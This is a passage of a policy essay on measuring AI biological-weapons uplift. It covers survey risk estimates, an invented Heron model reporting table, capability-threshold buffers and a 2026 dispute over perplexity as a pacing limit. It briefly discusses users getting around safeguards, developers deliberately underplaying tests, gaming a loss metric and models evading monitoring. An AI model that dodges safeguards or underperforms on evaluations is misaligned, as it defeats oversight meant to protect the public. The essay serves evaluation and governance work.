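Parry and colleagues' figures are the closest thing yet to a risk curve. As the share of novices who succeed rises from 5% to 25% to 50%, the median risk rises almost linearly, from 0.3% to 0.7% to 1.3%. If that is right, sudden changes in uplift would cause similarly sudden changes in risk. Applying these figures to the eight-model example gives a yearly risk of 0.3% for the first three models, 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.2% for the next three, and 1.3% for the last two.

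Righetti's model multiplies the number of people at each level of training by the shares who could make a virus, would avoid being stopped and would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that an attack starts an epidemic and by the likely number of deaths. With the AI help he assumes, the number of people capable of an attack rises about elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the added people have less training and Righetti assumes that such people are less likely to try.

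He also asked six experts and five superforecasters for their own estimates, and their median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. His scenario has a gain of ten percentage points, which is above the range for the Active Site trial's result, even though the trial's tasks were simpler than making influenza.

All these estimates are very uncertain. In the second survey, the middle half of the forecasters' baseline estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Righetti's 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it, so they overlap between 0.15% and 1.4%. The estimates help show which assumptions matter, but they can't show whether risk rose between one model and the next.

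The surveys suggest that risk could fall while scores rise. In the first survey, the experts' risk estimate dropped from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around their safeguards and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. Safeguards in mid-2025 were not good enough to prevent this. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the participants who used models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

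### What sceptics and worriers expect next

Sceptics point to how rarely anyone attempts a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If expertise were the main obstacle, more experts should have led to more attacks. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use them. An earlier review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), described research on AI and biological risk as being at an early stage and often speculative.

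On this argument, risk stays nearly flat whatever the scores do, because intent and practical execution limit it. Even a real jump in novices' laboratory skill would barely change it. The forecasters expected skill itself to rise only slowly. After seeing the 2025 result, they gave a median guess that 7% of the AI group would finish the core tasks in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

However, the historical record is only weak evidence for this. A 25-year period would pass without a large human-caused epidemic 93% of the time at a yearly risk of 0.3%, and 69% of the time at 1.5%, so decades without one are little help in telling which rate is right. Practical execution may not remain an obstacle either. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made sarin, a nerve agent, but released it so badly on the Tokyo subway in 1995 that it killed 14 people when it might have killed hundreds. Jasper Götting of SecureBio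 says that this operational side is less well understood than laboratory work, and current AI agents are already good at some kinds of logistics.

Those who think the trials understate the danger argue that the results depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The METR post notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can help diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, and that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The post's author still thinks the trial should lower most experts' estimates of the current risk. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

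Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to test. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers, such as a disgruntled virologist. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the Active Site trial, prior experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped with the cell task, but all the participants were close to beginners.

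If this side is right, the models of mid-2025 were near the bottom of the S-curve, and uplift should rise steeply as models stop giving wrong advice, perhaps while test scores keep rising steadily or level off. Repeating the trial with current models would test that prediction well. It would be a much weaker test of the forecasters' prediction, because 7% of 77 people is about five finishers, compared with four in the original trial.

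## What a continuous report would contain, and its costs

Only one laboratory trial has measured uplift, so for now any public record of dangerous capability has to rely mostly on test scores. Developers already have these scores for their own models. In a continuous report, they would publish the scores, with uncertainty estimates, from the same tests for each successive model. This would take more work than announcing a verdict, and critics doubt that it would be safe or that readers would understand it.

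### What goes into it

A developer would have to keep the tests and settings the same from one model to the next. If it gives a new model better software tools or a larger computing budget, it has to rerun the previous model with them too, or readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the model itself. It also has to give a margin of error for each score and explain what the margin covers, which Anthropic didn't do for its 2025 planning trial. An expert baseline helps people outside the field interpret a score, provided they know who the experts were and how long they had.

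Refusals should have their own column, because they reflect how the public version behaves rather than what the model is capable of. The developer should also describe how it tried to elicit each capability, since a low score may only mean that it made little effort. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. When a developer replaces a saturated test, it should run both the old and new tests on at least one model, so that readers can connect the two series of scores.

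The hardest item is an estimate of how far the model is from the next threshold. Anthropic once tried to build that distance into its policy.

### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, measured distance in "effective compute". This is roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken if training methods had not improved. A company that doubles its computing power and also finds a training method twice as efficient has quadrupled its effective compute. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. It aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous.

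With the sixfold buffer, the worst case is a model that just misses the trigger, at slightly under D/6, where D is the dangerous level. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at slightly under two thirds of D, and catches the model while it is still a factor of 1.5 short of danger. With a threefold buffer, the next test could come at almost 4D/3, well past the dangerous level. Even the sixfold buffer would leave only about two months after that test if effective compute grew tenfold a year.

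Anthropic also built caution into individual tests. In its tests of autonomous ability, a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because the company expected a 10% success rate to be easy to improve.

But the scheme worked only if Anthropic knew where D/6 was. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that it could not predict this with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, and it dropped the fixed figure from its new policy. To place a buffer, a developer needs to know how scores rise with effective compute and what score a dangerous model would get. Publishing scores for successive models would help show how scores rise, but finding the dangerous score takes trials with people.

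### One page on an invented model

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron 5 and announces, "We are treating Heron 5 as having reached our threshold for known biological weapons." On the same day it publishes this page.

| Measure | Heron 3 (January) | Heron 4 (June) | Heron 5 (November) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory problems, 400 questions, version without refusals | 38% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 | 51% ± 5 | experts 24%; company's line 60% |
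| Share of those questions the public version refused | 3% | 5% | 30% | |
| Long design task, average stages finished out of 10 | 4.1 ± 0.7 | 5.0 ± 0.7 | 5.8 ± 0.7 | experts 6.5 |
| Planning trial, uplift | 1.3 (0.8 to 2.1) | not run | 1.6 (1.0 to 2.6) | company must rule out 2.5 |
| Rare techniques, 200 questions, replaces a saturated quiz | not run | 22% ± 6 | 30% ± 6 | experts 18% |

Notes under the table describe the test conditions and the trend in scores. All three models had the same tools and budget for the long task, and two engineers spent ten days on each model trying to raise its scores. Heron 4's result on the long task comes from a rerun, since it had finished only 4.4 stages with the older tools. Scores on the laboratory problems have risen 13 points in ten months. At that pace they would reach 60% in about seven months, or three to eleven months allowing for the margin of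 error on Heron 5's score. The company treats a score of 60% as strong evidence that a model has crossed the threshold.

| Question | From the verdict | From the page |
|---|---|---|
| Is the company acting as if the model is dangerous? | yes | yes |
| Did ability jump with Heron 5? | no answer | no sign of it; gains of 7 points, then 6 |
| Why did the verdict change? | no answer | the top of the trial's range passed 2.5 |
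| Will the public version answer more biology questions correctly than Heron 4? | no answer | probably fewer, about 36% against 43% |
| When might the score reach 60%? | no answer | in three to eleven months |
| Could a novice with Heron 5 make a weapon? | no answer | no answer |

The 36% and 43% assume that the refused questions were typical of the test.

A careful reader can also see from the page how much the verdict depended on the trial's size. With twice as many people and the same uplift of 1.6, the range would have narrowed to about 1.1 to 2.2, and the company could have announced a "no".

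### What developers publish now

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a template. It provides a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, drawn up after consulting 23 experts. A developer that follows it explains which danger a test relates to and what result would rule that danger in or out. It also reports the number of questions, the marking method, the exact version of the model, the safeguards switched on during testing, the number of runs and the uncertainty. The more unusual items are the evidence that would overturn the developer's conclusion, a prediction of how models will do in the near future, notable disagreements among the people who interpreted the results, and how long they had before release.

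McCaslin and colleagues wrote the checklist because developers often left out basic details of their methods and sometimes modified published tests without clearly explaining the changes. The 2025 documents in which Epoch AI found no clear thresholds for individual tests would lose marks on the checklist.

The checklist grades how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test can pass if the developer describes it fully. It applies to one model report at a time, and no item requires the scores of earlier models or a rerun of those models after a test changes. Two reports could therefore satisfy every item, and readers still couldn't plot a trend from one model to the next.

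System cards usually compare a new model with its predecessors, though not always in numbers. In the short model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives index scores for general ability (167.93 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 169.12 for Claude Opus 5.5) but describes the ability to help develop novel weapons in words. It places Claude Haiku 5.5 "below" Claude Opus 5 and "well below" Sonnet 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5 "similar to or below" Opus 5. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because if Sonnet 5.5 is no better than Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 can't trail Sonnet 5.5 by more than it trails Opus 5. Scores with margins of error would let readers see whether the differences between these models were meaningful.

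Anthropic's Risk Reports are broader. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), distinguishes the risk Anthropic's own models add from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It rates the risk from novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". A verbal scale has more steps than a pass/fail verdict, but it still hides any change within a step. The reports don't accompany each release, although Anthropic has promised a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

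The law does not fill the gap. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't prescribe common tests. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can do this. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

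Regulators who receive the full documents have trouble too. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026), biological tests are hard to compare across companies because methods, baselines and formats differ. GovAI also found that companies pay less consistent attention to versions for vetted users, which may have weaker filters, and that outsiders can see little of how companies respond to worrying findings. Its priorities include a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. It also wants companies to report how well their safeguards hold up, test the versions they give to vetted users, and set up monitoring and incident reporting after release. The Heron page would meet only the request for standard uplift reporting, and only if other companies used the same format.

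### What publication could cost

Nobody can learn to make a pathogen from a test score, but an attacker could learn from a breakdown by stage which stages a model handles reliably, and from a column of refusal rates which model to ask. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out of the report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body. Heron's developer could publish the average number of stages finished without saying which ones, and give refusal rates only to the institute. Readers would then have to trust the institute, as they now have to trust the company.

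Anthropic has a procedure of this kind for Risk Reports. It promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version and share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. Any outside reviewer of a report also comments publicly on whether the redactions were justified.

Once a score has consequences, companies also have a reason to manipulate it. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. An AI company that wanted a low score could simply put less effort into elicitation. Pass/fail verdicts are just as vulnerable because they depend on the same tests, and they give outsiders less to check. In a series, a score that falls while the others rise stands out. It would be harder to spot a company that reduced its effort a little with each model, so outside testers such as SecureBio and the AI Security Institute need to run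 some of the tests.

It is fair to criticize Anthropic's two index scores for false precision, because the company reports them to two decimal places with no margin of error. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index also depends on its formula and choice of tests. Publishing the component scores next to an index lets readers see whether a rise came from all the tests or from one, but it doesn't settle how much weight each test deserves.

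Many readers want to know whether a model is dangerous and will not study a table. Some who do study it will see a jump anyway, as people did in the lake experiment. The report can still put the verdict at the top of the page, so that people who read only that line are no worse off than now. Journalists who read further can check whether a capability jumped before reporting that it did.

The least discussed drawback is the extra work. Model reports already involve many teams working to tight commercial schedules, and a continuous report would also require rerunning tests on old models. Companies save effort where they can. For example, Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's biological and chemical ability because the model was not at the frontier. Running automated tests on every model and human trials on a few would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the report shows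 the gaps, as the Heron table does.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the two largest American AI companies argued in public about a continuous measure. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and published OpenAI's own figures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next, and the formula averages over many tokens:

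perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The average inside the brackets is the "loss". Pachocki measured it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before reinforcement learning trains it to solve problems. He suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

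Anthropic's 2023 policy gave loss on a test set as an example of how to track effective compute.

A graded measure can produce a false plateau and a false jump if it measures the wrong thing. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog commentary, describes OpenAI's curve as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. OpenAI's virology scores rose fairly steadily across both periods, but anyone who tracked biological danger by perplexity would have seen almost no change before the designation of July 2025, and then a leap in 2026.

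Part of the curve's shape may also come from how it was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though the blog expresses doubt. It also reports that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, and the curve may not correct for this. If a model gives each of two short tokens a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2. If a new scheme merges the pair into one token, the same model gives it a probability of 0.25, and its perplexity doubles to 4.

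Anthropic replied on 4 December with Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it is a flawed basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

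凤凰网科技 also reports Kaplan's other objections. A company could change its training to make the loss figure worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. He proposed also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

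In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the outside analysts Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) mostly accept the flaws but still favour the proposal as one part of a larger scheme. They point out that a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero, but might otherwise be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from honest changes in method. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so that relaxing or breaking the limit would cause a real jump in capability.

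Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, general ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% range: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from given, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

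Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Anthropic's sixfold buffer failed for a similar reason. A company can't use a smooth curve to decide when to act unless someone has worked out what the points on it mean for an attacker, so for biology, perplexity is a poor substitute for virology tests and uplift trials. Still, the exchange weakens one argument for secrecy. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and within two weeks OpenAI's main rival had published its own figures.

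### A graded record with a trigger

A company can publish the curve and still commit itself to a yes-or-no decision. It would state in advance which results require which safeguards, then publish every result, whether or not it reached a threshold. Heron's developer might promise stronger biology filters once the top of the trial's range reaches 2.5 or the laboratory score reaches 60%. It should also say when it would remove them, such as after two larger trials in a row with the top of the range below 2.5, so that one lucky result can't reverse the verdict.

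A trigger can depend on the slope of the curve as well as its height. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes such a trigger for automated AI research. A model can cross that threshold if progress in AI doubles in speed compared with both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models. The doubling must also plausibly be due in large part to automation. In the company's example, effective compute grows ninefold a year at baseline, and doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one, for 81-fold growth.

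The Heron models usually gain six or seven points on the laboratory problems with each release. The developer could promise to run a new trial with people whenever a model gains more than 13 points in one release. Heron 5 would not trigger this rule. A Heron 6 that scored 66% would, and it would also pass the 60% line. The rule can catch a sudden gain while the score is still low, but the line is needed to catch steady growth that never includes a large enough gain to trigger the rule.

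For an open-weight release, the trigger has to be set lower by as many points as outsiders might later add to the model's score. With an allowance of ten points, Heron 5's 51% would count as 61%, which is over the 60% line.
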